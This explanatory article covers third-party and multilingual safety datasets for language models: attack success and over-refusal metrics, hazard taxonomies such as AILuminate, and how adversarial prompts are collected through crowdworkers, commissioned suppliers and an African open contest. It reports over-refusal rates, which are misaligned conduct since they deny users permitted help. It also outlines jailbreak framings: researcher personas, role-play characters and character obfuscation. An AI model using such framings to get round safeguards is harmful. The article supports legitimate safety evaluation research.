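# Third-party adversarial and multilingual safety datasets for language models, and the experts who build them

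## What third-party safety datasets are

A safety dataset for language models is a collection of test prompts, with rules for judging the answers, used to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Many of the prompts are adversarial, meaning they are written to draw out answers the model should not give. The dataset is third-party when its builders neither develop nor sell the model under test. University groups, government institutes and non-profit bodies all build such datasets, at first mostly in English and now in a growing number of other languages. Some recruit people from outside machine learning, such as specialists who can tell whether an answer about medicines would really help someone do harm, and native speakers who can tell whether a prompt in Somali or Bengali sounds like something a native speaker would write. Recruiting these experts takes time and money, and a team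 can build a multilingual test without them by using machine translation and automatic scoring, so it is worth asking at each step whether they improve the measurement.

### From a prompt to a rate

Suppose a public library offers its readers a chat assistant and forbids it to reveal what anyone else has borrowed. A tester writes a prompt in which the user claims to be a reader's sister and asks for the titles on his card. The prompt goes to the system under test, which consists of the language model, the library's instructions to it (the system prompt) and any filters on incoming and outgoing text. A judge, either a person or a second language model, then assesses the answer using a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge labels the answer "unsafe" if it lists the titles, and "safe" if it declines or explains how her brother can look up his own record.

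A single label reveals little about a system, so the tester repeats the exercise with, say, 200 adversarial prompts. If 30 of the answers are unsafe, the tester reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 15%, which is the percentage of adversarial prompts that received an unsafe answer. A lower ASR is better, but the figure depends heavily on which prompts the tester chose and how strictly the judge labeled the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASR comparisons often fail to support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer.

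Most studies use software to score models' answers. Of the 42 studies tabulated in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), 26 used automated scoring alone, 12 combined it with human judgement and four relied on people only. Slightly more than half used a language model as a judge. Model judges also make errors, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing institutes, tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Looking for the words of a refusal is not enough either. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, points out that a model may appear to refuse and still supply the harmful information.

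A system that refused every request would have an ASR of 0% and be useless. Testers therefore add benign counterparts, which are harmless prompts that resemble the adversarial ones. In the library example, a reader might ask for the titles on her own card. Refusing such a request is over-refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the percentage of benign counterparts that the system refuses. XSTest, a public dataset that appears often in this literature, includes questions about computer processes and garden weeds that use words such as "kill" harmlessly.

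Safe prompts that resemble harmful ones can reveal unnecessary refusals that ordinary questions miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences against adversarial prompts on diffusion language models. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12% of the time, and the defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

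A low over-refusal rate needs checking too. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for Indian languages, reports 0% over-refusal on XSTest, but the filter recognised only 58.57% of the unsafe prompts. Its accuracy over the whole set was 58.67%. With no over-refusal, those two figures can be this close only if well under 1% of the scored prompts counted as benign, yet more than half of XSTest's 450 prompts are benign. The published percentages fit a run in which only one prompt counted as benign, so the 0% figure is probably uninformative.

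A figure for English can't be assumed to hold for other languages either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives over-refusal rates on minimal pairs, benign prompts that differ as little as possible from harmful ones. The open model Olmo declined 47.9% of them in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic, while a Llama model declined more in Amharic (25.0%) than in Czech (11.3%).

### Fixed datasets, live probing and tests of knowledge

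*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) describes SomaliBench, a small, fixed dataset that pairs 100 English prompts with 100 Somali counterparts across seven categories of harm, including misinformation, privacy and self-harm. Half of the English prompts come from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, both existing datasets. Anyone with the file can give the same 200 prompts to another model and compare the results. The file has to contain harmful requests, because testing whether a model refuses requires asking for something a safe model should decline.

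In live red teaming, by contrast, testers converse with the system and adapt their approach to each answer. They can follow up weaknesses that the writers of a fixed dataset did not foresee. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI* that static benchmarks allow standardised comparison, while many high-impact risks come to light through dynamic testing and failures in actual use. But two red teams will not ask the same questions, so differences in their findings may reflect the testers as much as the systems. The term "red teaming" is also used inconsistently. NAAIMES applies it to automated refusal testing, although that works like testing with a fixed dataset, in which the system answers set prompts and its answers are then judged.

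Tests of dangerous knowledge put specialist biology or chemistry questions to a model, and a high score suggests that the model could help someone build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such evaluations, draws on consultation with 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A refusal is the desired response to an adversarial prompt in a safety dataset, but in a knowledge test it hides what the model is capable of. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators who want the upper bound of a capability may need to reword prompts until the model refuses less. A model with a low attack success rate (ASR) can therefore still have dangerous knowledge.

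The loop assumes a system that only talks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes questioning a model like a chatbot as an earlier method. Testers have more to record when a system acts through software tools. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the available tools, the software around the system and the resources the tester allowed it.

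### Degrees of third-party status

A tester can be a third party for some parts of a test but not others, because different people can control the choice of prompts, access to the model, the running of the test and the publication of the result.

At a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said it is standard practice for companies to write their own tests and grade themselves. Regulators mostly accept this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which ninety record self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either.

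A developer can also invite or pay outsiders to test its model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, uses the term "third-party" for assessments that confirm or complement the work of internal teams. The company sets the terms whether it pays for the test or only agrees to it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges, and there has already been tension over the publication of findings. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators usually get only black-box access, meaning that they can send prompts and read answers but cannot look inside the model. This is too little for many kinds of audit but enough to run a prompt dataset, which helps explain why outsiders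 build so many of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. Under a literal reading of the definition, each company is a third party to the other's model, though as a competitor it has a stake in the results.

A consortium spreads control more widely, because developers, academics and other members agree on a common test. AILuminate, the benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one example. No single developer sets the rules, but companies whose models are tested help write the test.

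Government institutes do not sell models, and some can test models on data that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has launched evaluations on blind datasets. The institutes still need developers' cooperation. OpenAI describes its work with the American and British institutes as testing partnerships and credits them with concrete improvements to its systems.

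An unaffiliated academic group chooses its own prompts and can publish without anyone's permission, but others may control the computers, model access and grants it depends on. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to repeat the test and continue their work over time. Among twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, those that controlled the design of their tests but not the infrastructure achieved at most partial independence.

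The same division of labour appears among governments. For a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, though they note that this does not settle whether it could have repeated the work alone. They distinguish the authority to contribute tasks, data or languages from the authority to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. A native speaker may have only the first kind, and readers cannot tell from a dataset's list of contributors who had the second.

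### Languages other than English

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and testing in English doesn't measure how this affects safety in other languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites two datasets that measure the effect. On MultiJail, models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. On S-Eval, the safety score was 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili.

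Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences in their survey *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They selected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, recorded which languages each one studied, and found a persistent and growing gap between English and other languages. This method misses papers on toxic language whose abstracts use neither word. A 2026 survey, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, criticizes that survey and others like it for lacking a formal review method and grouping African languages under a generic "low-resource" label.

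*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a catalogue of 144 safety datasets from 2025, 113 were exclusively in English. The other 31, about one in five, included a language other than English.

Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed safety research that covers languages other than English and found that researchers divide their attention unevenly among those languages. Because the review excluded English-only work, its figures can't be used to work out what share of safety research covers other languages. Their Google Scholar search in May 2025 returned about 2,500 papers. They worked down the results until two pages in a row added nothing and stopped at the tenth page, so they screened only a fraction of the papers. After adding papers from an earlier survey and a second search tool, they had 68 candidates and kept 43. They report leaving out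 papers on a single language, but ten of the datasets they count cover only one, and their total is 42 in some places and 43 in others.

The overall pattern is strong enough that such errors matter little. The datasets cover 111 languages, but Chinese appears in 22, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. When languages are sorted into six classes by how much digital text and technology they have, 89.7% of the datasets include at least one language from the richest class. Only 7.7% include one from the poorest, which the percentages imply is three datasets. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly state that they contain adversarial examples, so there may be considerably fewer adversarial tests beyond English than the total number of datasets suggests. The included papers run only to June 2025, before SomaliBench and AfriGuard, and coverage of African languages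 has improved since.

"Low-resource" in these surveys usually means that a language has little digital text and few language tools. Mustafa and Wu distinguish this from a lack of evaluations in the language and a lack of institutions able to build and maintain them. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers and still counts as low-resource because it has little digital text, but researchers have written safety benchmarks specifically for it. Few such benchmarks exist for the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, or for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. More text would help developers train models in those languages, but they would still need evaluations to find out whether the models are safe.

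Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, seven of which focus on low-resource languages. For comparison, they included ten benchmarks of general ability, nine of which focus on such languages. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because they used those ten as reference points for method. Even so, the ten show that research communities already know how to collect material from native speakers of these languages, though few have yet done so for safety.

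## Defining harms and acceptable answers

Before anyone writes a prompt, the builders of a safety dataset have to decide which answers count as harmful. They write a standard that defines the categories of harm (the hazard taxonomy) and gives judges rules for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Suppose a user asks a model to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only creates panic, and the model translates it faithfully. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, label this answer unsafe because it glamorises smoking and carries no warning. The translation would probably pass under AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, whose suicide and self-harm category allows answers that encourage smoking because smokers do not smoke in order to hurt themselves. A strict judge could still fail it under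 another category, which forbids statements that a dangerous activity is categorically safe.

Two datasets can share a safety category but define it differently. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural benchmark, adapts its categories from an earlier MLCommons taxonomy but applies them according to the law of the user's country, such as Singapore's restrictions on importing e-cigarettes or India's on medical imaging for sex selection. AILuminate treats all countries alike, so advice on taking an e-cigarette to Singapore could count against a model in one benchmark but not the other. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, reports that the field has no full consensus on how to define safety categories, and that organisations' custom definitions make models harder to compare.

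### The AILuminate standard

An MLCommons working group chose AILuminate's hazards by consensus. The group was open to anyone but made up mainly of researchers and engineers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sorts the 12 hazard categories into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). The nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes (from fraud to hacking), intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings, and testers may switch them off. Sexual content, for example, may be wanted in one product but unacceptable in an app for children.

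A "hazard" here is a possible source of harm. The taxonomy classifies answers by their content and does not estimate how likely they are to hurt anyone or how badly.

For most crimes, an answer may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rule for child sexual exploitation is stricter: an answer may give information about the subject but may not describe abuse. "Hate" covers only attacks on people's sensitive personal characteristics, so an answer may demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. Defamation requires a verifiably false statement that is likely to injure a living person's reputation. The standard explicitly permits such falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years, but neither prohibits nor permits them about people who died more recently. Two annotators could therefore disagree about an invented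 scandal involving a politician who died ten years ago.

Annotators follow eight rules when applying these definitions. They must follow the policy rather than their own beliefs, and judge the answer rather than the prompt, although the prompt can be evidence of what the user wants. When content is truly ambiguous, annotators assume benign intent, and they flag cases they cannot decide for review.

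A model may also repeat common knowledge, much as a search engine would, unless the user has shown malicious intent. Common knowledge here means information that is general and too indirect to act on. Even if the user seems harmless, the model may not go beyond it in ways that enable crime or self-harm, whether by giving obscure facts or by combining public ones into a plan of action. Annotators therefore need some idea of what is obscure in a field, and a chemist and a layperson may well judge that differently.

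A character in a story may say things that a model must not say to a user, and an answer may discuss hateful views for educational purposes. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, annotators check only whether the answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct.

A user might ask for a scene in which a teenager boasts to her cousin about riding the bus without a ticket and urges him to try it. The answer is acceptable because a character does the urging. If the model itself urged the user to dodge fares, it would be encouraging a nonviolent crime. The narrative rule applies only to encouragement, though. If the girl also explained in usable detail how to forge a bus pass, an annotator would have to consider whether the scene gave readers more than common knowledge.

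If a voter asks when her polling station closes, one model might correctly answer "8 pm", while another wrongly answers "6 pm, but please check with your election office". Under AILuminate's rules, the correct answer fails because it is electoral advice without a disclaimer, and the wrong one passes. Annotators can apply this rule without knowing electoral law, medicine or tax. The drawback is that "specialised advice" only measures whether a model adds caveats. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark ignores, along with bias and environmental impact.

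MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, to look for unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm that an average annotator might miss. The psychiatrists suggested that the benchmark take into account how strongly the user's prompt indicates suicidal thoughts when judging each answer. Version 1.0 does not use this method. Ghosh and colleagues write that a future release may, and they leave the project's findings to a separate report.

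The names of AILuminate's categories can also mislead readers of its results. Annotators mark an answer unsafe if it breaks the rules of any category, but the benchmark records the failure under the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads to an answer that helps with fraud, the model's defamation result gets worse.

### Regulations, AI laws and a company's policy

The MLCommons group wrote its own definitions, whereas Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) took the hazards in *SoSBENCH* from published regulations and standards. Its 3,000 prompts cover chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology, with 500 for each field. Experts picked out the substances and concepts classified as hazardous in documents from US agencies, United Nations bodies and the National Fire Protection Association. For chemistry, they kept only materials with the highest rating for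 both flammability and instability. The team then looked up alternative names, such as trade names and formulas, so that a model needs specialist knowledge to recognise what a prompt is about.

Regulators decided which subjects are dangerous, and outsiders can check those sources, which is an advantage. But fire ratings are used by emergency crews to handle materials safely, and they don't determine how much a chatbot may explain about those materials. While building the dataset, the team used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from the model developer Meta, to help decide which answers are dangerous.

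SoSBench leaves out dangers that the chosen documents do not list. It also leaves out terms for which none of three small, weakly protected models gave a harmful answer to any version of the question. Jiang and colleagues infer that stronger models would either refuse such prompts or lack the knowledge to answer. This inference is doubtful for the most difficult material, because a stronger model may know what the small ones did not. Some ordinary harms are rare in the dataset because chemistry seldom involves fraud or privacy, and the team preferred not to contrive prompts that combine them.

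*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests safety filters in 13 language settings and draws its harm categories from 17 laws and policies on AI from 13 jurisdictions. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document article by article, in the original language. A second step merged overlapping rules and grouped the rest into categories. What counts as harmful therefore depends on legislators and officials, but also on how a language model turned their decisions into rules.

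The documents differ widely in legal standing. They include enacted laws, bills from Brazil and Turkey, guidance such as NIST's risk management framework, and Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat them as policy settings for a test, not as uniformly binding rules, and make no claim about whether a real system complies with the law.

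Many of these rules concern developers' conduct. A law may require a company to monitor its system or disclose that content is AI-generated, and BabelSafe turns such a duty into a scenario in which someone tries to evade it. The Japanese list has seven categories, including the duty to cooperate with government policy and obstructing the promotion of research and development. None of the seven mentions self-harm, which has its own category in AILuminate.

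The way the team extracted rules also affects the categories. The Italian and Spanish settings both rest on the EU AI Act alone, yet the Italian list has 13 categories and the Spanish list has nine. The two lists may contain much the same rules in different groupings, but a filter's results by category would not be comparable between them. To test stability, Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction five times in each of five languages. Two judge models found that, on average, all the categories and 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. The test compared results only within each language.

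Legal professionals also compared the rules with the laws in their primary language, and three graduate researchers in AI regulation checked the rules further. They found that the rules closely reflect the sources. This is good evidence that the rules match the documents, but it does not show that breaking a rule would hurt anyone. For each language, people who speak it as a first or primary language then labelled a sample of 80 finished items, with ten annotators for each item. Their labels agreed with the dataset's 81.6% of the time on average.

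Yang and colleagues based C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark, on an internal safety policy. They divided the policy into 269 risk points and wrote a question and a statement for each, mostly by hand. They then disguised these 538 prompts in 21 ways, which produced another 8,877. They tested four models, whose answers make up 37,660 records. Most of the team work for SparkShield or iFLYTEK, and iFLYTEK develops its own language models, so it competes with the developers of the models tested.

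Three language models proposed a label for each answer, and a fourth reviewed the answers on which their labels differed. Three safety experts then independently labelled 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases in which all three labels differed. The experts' decisions replaced the models' labels for those answers.

As in AILuminate, the labels in C-SafeQA apply to answers rather than prompts. AILuminate's annotators lean towards "benign" when content is ambiguous, whereas C-SafeQA has a third label, "disputed", and Yang and colleagues leave disputed answers out of the unsafe rate. They also hold a model responsible for harmful text that it merely translates, paraphrases or encodes, unless it adds criticism or some other safeguard, which is why the sentence about smoking fails.

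The policy itself is private. Readers see only seven broad categories: sexual and vulgar content, violence and terrorism, religious and cult-related content, unethical content, risks to minors, illegal and non-compliant activities, and "other". They can recalculate the rates from the published labels but cannot look up the rule that an answer broke. "Other", the least descriptive category, had the highest average unsafe rate among the disguised prompts, at 23.59%. C-SafeQA also has no set of benign prompts, so it cannot measure over-refusal.

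### One global standard or several local ones

A shared standard makes results easier to compare. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) adopts AILuminate's taxonomy for this reason, and SalamahBench uses the MLCommons categories for Arabic. MLCommons kept the same taxonomy for its benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) so that testers can compare a system's results with and without an attack. Ghosh and colleagues intend the physical and nonphysical categories as a minimum for every region and expect some developers to be stricter.

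Even a minimum standard reflects the people who wrote it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their team, though global and multilingual, wrote in American English and in line with US cultural norms. They also held no public comment period. Their standard permits demeaning people for their politics, for example, which people elsewhere might not allow. Later contributors had limited ability to change such choices. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists on Hindi prompts for two of the existing categories. In Adan and colleagues' terms, Tattle had authority to contribute data but not to define harm.

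*ScopeBench* (2026) extends the criticism to safety benchmarks in general, which apply the same standard of harm whatever the user's culture. It labels each norm as universal or culturally specific and tests whether models respect the difference. Of 21 models, 19 gave harmful responses more often to statements that treated a universal norm as a local custom than to statements that treated a local custom as universal. Anyone who writes a local standard has to avoid both errors.

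The argument for local standards is that outsiders will miss harms they do not know about. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2026), which has 21,640 samples in eight Southeast Asian languages, argues that local people should write benchmarks from the start. Models and safety filters performed worse on it than on English texts, but local definitions of harm may not be the reason, since the systems may be worse at these languages in general. *XL-SafetyBench* takes a similar approach, with attacks specific to each of ten countries.

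MLCommons now accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges in *Expanding AILuminate* that today's benchmarks mainly suit English text and leave significant gaps elsewhere. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), also from MLCommons, describes work with regional partners on hazards specific to cultures in East and South Asia.

Local law is a convenient source for a local standard, but it can forbid legitimate political speech. China's measures on generative AI, which are among BabelSafe's sources, prohibit content that incites subversion of state power. In 2009 a Chinese court imprisoned the writer Liu Xiaobo on a charge of inciting subversion, citing several of his essays and Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. He won the Nobel Peace Prize the following year. A benchmark that followed such a law closely could mark a sympathetic summary of the manifesto as unsafe, while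 a test of over-refusal elsewhere could penalise a model for declining to write one. Outsiders cannot tell how C-SafeQA would treat such a summary, because none of its public category names mentions politics and its detailed policy is private.

Native speakers can explain what the law forbids and what their neighbours find offensive, but this knowledge does not determine which political speech a model should refuse. People in the same country disagree about this, and where criticising the government is a crime, annotators may not feel free to call such criticism acceptable. SEA-SafeguardBench lists "culturally sensitive political speech" among Southeast Asia's safety concerns, which could cover both incitement against a minority and criticism of a ruler.

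Pluralis scores safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer that breaks a gift-giving taboo need not count as dangerous. But its cultural scale gives the highest severity rating to both breaches of local law and violations of communal taboos, so criticism that a government has banned could receive that rating too. If builders published the source of each local rule alongside the labels, users could recalculate the results without the rules they consider illegitimate.

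## Collecting and filtering adversarial prompts

Once builders have defined the harms, they collect prompts by commissioning writers, running open contests, reusing older datasets, or having a language model draft prompts for people to select from. Most large datasets combine two or more of these methods. Each method produces some kinds of prompt more readily than others, and filtering can reduce that bias or add to it.

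### Crowdworkers and the first shared lists

One of the first large public collections came from a developer testing its own models, so it was not third-party. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with its models and try to make them behave badly. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two answers, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks, about 35% of which succeeded by the workers' ratings.

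Anthropic paid most of the workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some of them reused a template that asked for insults, changing a word or two each time. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues checked that their main findings did not depend on these prolific workers, but anyone who reuses the prompts still gets a dataset shaped largely by those workers' habits.

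The workers also missed some kinds of attack. Nobody asked for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on Python code. The released data also contains no attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, though Anthropic's own staff found that this made one model misbehave. It is also hard to tell which attacks worked, so a builder who kept only the "successful" ones would be filtering on an unreliable label. When reviewers rated 1,000 attacks again using the five-point scale, the agreement between all the raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

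Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions and methods in detail because the field had no shared norms. They did not set a standard, but other teams reused parts of their work. Meta, for example, used opening prompts from the collection to train the first version of its safety classifier, Llama Guard.

HarmBench set a standard for testing automated attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work, and showed that the length at which a tester cuts off the model's answer could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. They fixed that length at 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and supplied a common classifier and list of 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Each behaviour describes something the model should not do. An attack method turns that description into one or more prompts, so testers can compare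 many methods on the same list.

The HarmBench team had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide to write the list of behaviours by hand. The companies whose models HarmBench tests therefore indirectly influenced its definition of harm. The team modelled 200 of the behaviours on older collections, including AdvBench. It also removed or altered "dual-intent" requests, which many people make for good reasons. For example, security engineers need encryption code as much as ransomware developers do.

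Mazeika and colleagues also wanted behaviours for which a model would help a criminal more than a search engine would. One of them sampled 20 behaviours from each of several sets and searched Google for the answers. The search succeeded for half of the AdvBench sample and none of the sample of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with a specific background text. The test was small, and the person running it knew which set each behaviour came from, but it suggests that many AdvBench prompts test whether a model refuses and are a poor measure of how much harm an answer would add.

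JailbreakBench, also from 2024, standardised the record-keeping with a public leaderboard and a repository of the prompts that attackers used, so that others can rerun them. Its list pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same themes. Roughly half the harmful behaviours are new, and the rest come from AdvBench and the collections behind HarmBench.

Reusing prompts saves work and lets testers compare new results with old ones, but it makes apparently separate datasets overlap. AdvBench material appears in JailbreakBench, shaped part of HarmBench and supplies half of SomaliBench, whose other half comes from HarmBench. Good results on all four are therefore less than four independent pieces of evidence. Developers have also had years to train on these public prompts. Even if its Somali is excellent, a Somali test assembled this way covers harms that English-speaking researchers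 thought of.

### Commissioned prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons wanted new prompts for AILuminate and bought them. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it considered more than 25 organisations, some of which it already knew and some of which answered a global call for expressions of interest. It invited six to submit full proposals and sit for an interview. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on five criteria:

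- organisational strength and communication
- strength of the proposal
- previous work and expertise
- method
- cost

They combined the scores in a weighted average. A seventh member managed the process and gave no scores. After a second round of interviews, MLCommons chose three core suppliers. It invited several other organisations to run pilot projects for later versions.

The suppliers delivered roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly across the 12 hazards and two user personas. The "naive" persona is a malicious or vulnerable user who asks directly for harmful material. The "knowledgeable" persona has the same aims but knows a little about AI safety, and might claim to be a safety researcher to get an answer. Neither is an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

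MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons grades systems on the official set, which it keeps confidential, and holds further prompts in reserve. Because both sets come from the same pool, a system's practice result should be a fair guide to its official result, unless the developer has tuned the system to the practice prompts.

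MLCommons required every prompt to be novel, though suppliers could write variants of a novel "seed" prompt if the variants were not essentially the same. Suppliers had to hand over any templates they used and declare whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt. MLCommons told them to avoid public sources and forbade them to license the prompts to anyone else. It did not search the web for copies, so it relied on the suppliers' word that the prompts were new.

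To check the prompts' diversity, MLCommons compared their lengths with those in two other collections, one from real users of a chatbot site. It also used software to sort the prompts by meaning into 13 clusters, which GPT-4 named. GPT-4 used two names, "violent crimes" and "intellectual property", twice each. That left 11 distinct names for 12 hazards, so at least one hazard probably did not form its own cluster.

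To check realism, 15 volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts in four languages. That is at most 750 prompts, about 3% of the number in the two English sets alone. Ghosh and colleagues report that all suppliers generally passed. A check of this size would catch a supplier whose work was bad throughout, but could easily miss a weak batch of prompts within one hazard.

MLCommons also decided against some safeguards, such as recording the demographics of the people who wrote the prompts and taking prompts from systems in real use. Without the demographics, nobody can tell from its records whether, for example, young men wrote most of the prompts about self-harm.

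Ghosh and colleagues call the prompts "human-created", but one supplier describes a process in which a model did much of the drafting. Toloka says in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* that its experts first wrote 200 "golden" prompts. Its team then divided the hazards into 375 subcategories and combined these with personas, scenarios and ways of phrasing a request. A language model generated prompts for the combinations, using the golden prompts as examples, and trained experts accepted, improved or rejected the results. Toloka delivered 12,000 prompts in English, with French translations, in six weeks.

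A grid of this kind ensures coverage of rare subjects that an open call might miss, such as sword swallowing, one of Toloka's examples. The experts can reject bad prompts, but they are unlikely to notice good ones that the model didn't generate. The 200 golden prompts also influence the style of the generated prompts. If the experts who wrote them all phrase a threat the same way, the model will probably repeat that phrasing thousands of times. Toloka's account is also an advertisement, and it doesn't include the number of drafts its experts rejected.

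### An open contest in 18 African languages

The African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark came from a contest that GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators, launched in March 2026 with Zindi, a platform for data-science competitions (GSMA, 2026). The contest, *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (Zindi, 2026), offered $5,000 in prizes, including $2,000 for the winner, and let anyone enter, alone or in a team of up to four.

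For each attack, entrants submitted the prompt in its original language, an English version, the model's response and labels for the type of attack and the risk. The contest ran from 20 March to 19 April and brought in 42,329 attacks from 320 participants. The finished benchmark, published on 29 July, has 4,216 tests from 307 of the participants, or about 10% of the number of attacks submitted.

A Zindi organiser who posts as meganomaly (2026) described the process in *Final Scores Are Live*. It had five stages:

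1. **Validation.** The organisers removed attacks with missing information, unsupported languages or the wrong target model.
2. **Deduplication.** Software compared the meaning of prompts across languages and removed thousands of repeats, including slightly altered copies of the sample attacks.
3. **Quality scoring.** Two language models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored each attack out of 20 for its validity, the evidence that the model had failed, the accuracy of the labels, and whether the attack was non-trivial or culturally specific. A third model, Claude Sonnet, settled disagreements.
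4. **Reproduction.** The organisers ran the attack again, and it had to produce the unsafe behaviour reliably. Refusals and broken output did not count.
5. **Selection.** For the contest ranking, they used only the strongest submission from each participant or team.

Many entrants uploaded several revisions of their work, so the 42,329 submissions probably include the same attack many times over, and the 10% yield does not mean that nine in ten attacks were bad. The organisers reported "thousands" of duplicates but gave no count for any other stage, so it is impossible to tell how many attacks were rejected because they did not work and how many because someone had already submitted them.

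The fourth stage was necessary because entrants supplied the model's responses themselves. *Scoring Update* (2026), an early notice from meganomaly, announced stricter checks on authenticity, and one participant reported in a reply that an invented response had passed the automatic scorer. But requiring attacks to reproduce reliably also excludes those that work one time in five, which an attacker can try five times. Another participant complained that prompts using odd characters to disguise words scored zero although the model did fail. If that was still true in the final scoring, the benchmark contains too few attacks of this type.

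It is unclear how much people contributed to the final selection. In April, meganomaly promised in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* (2026) that humans would do the final evaluation, but the May account mentions only language models as judges. The uncertainty matters most for cultural specificity, because a model that handles Hausa or Igbo poorly is poorly suited to judging whether a prompt reflects life in northern or south-eastern Nigeria.

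The article *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* on tech.africa credits the benchmark to people who speak the languages. Many entrants surely do, but the rules didn't require proof, so someone could have entered machine translations. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, instead sought out experts for a red-teaming challenge on bias. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes how partner institutes helped it find groups of experts in each country, who worked out together what stereotypes look like there before testing began. Inviting experts provides more reliable local knowledge, but an open contest reaches people the organisers would never have thought to invite.

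The tech.africa headline also understates the number of languages. Zindi counts 18, and GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* lists the shares of the eight most common, which add up to 95%. The benchmark does not yet include results for any model.

### Keeping the prompts that beat a probe model

The African contest kept only attacks that made particular models fail. Models used this way are called probe models. Selecting prompts with a probe model saves effort, because a prompt that every system refuses is no use for comparing them. But it also makes the dataset harder for systems that resemble the probe model than for others.

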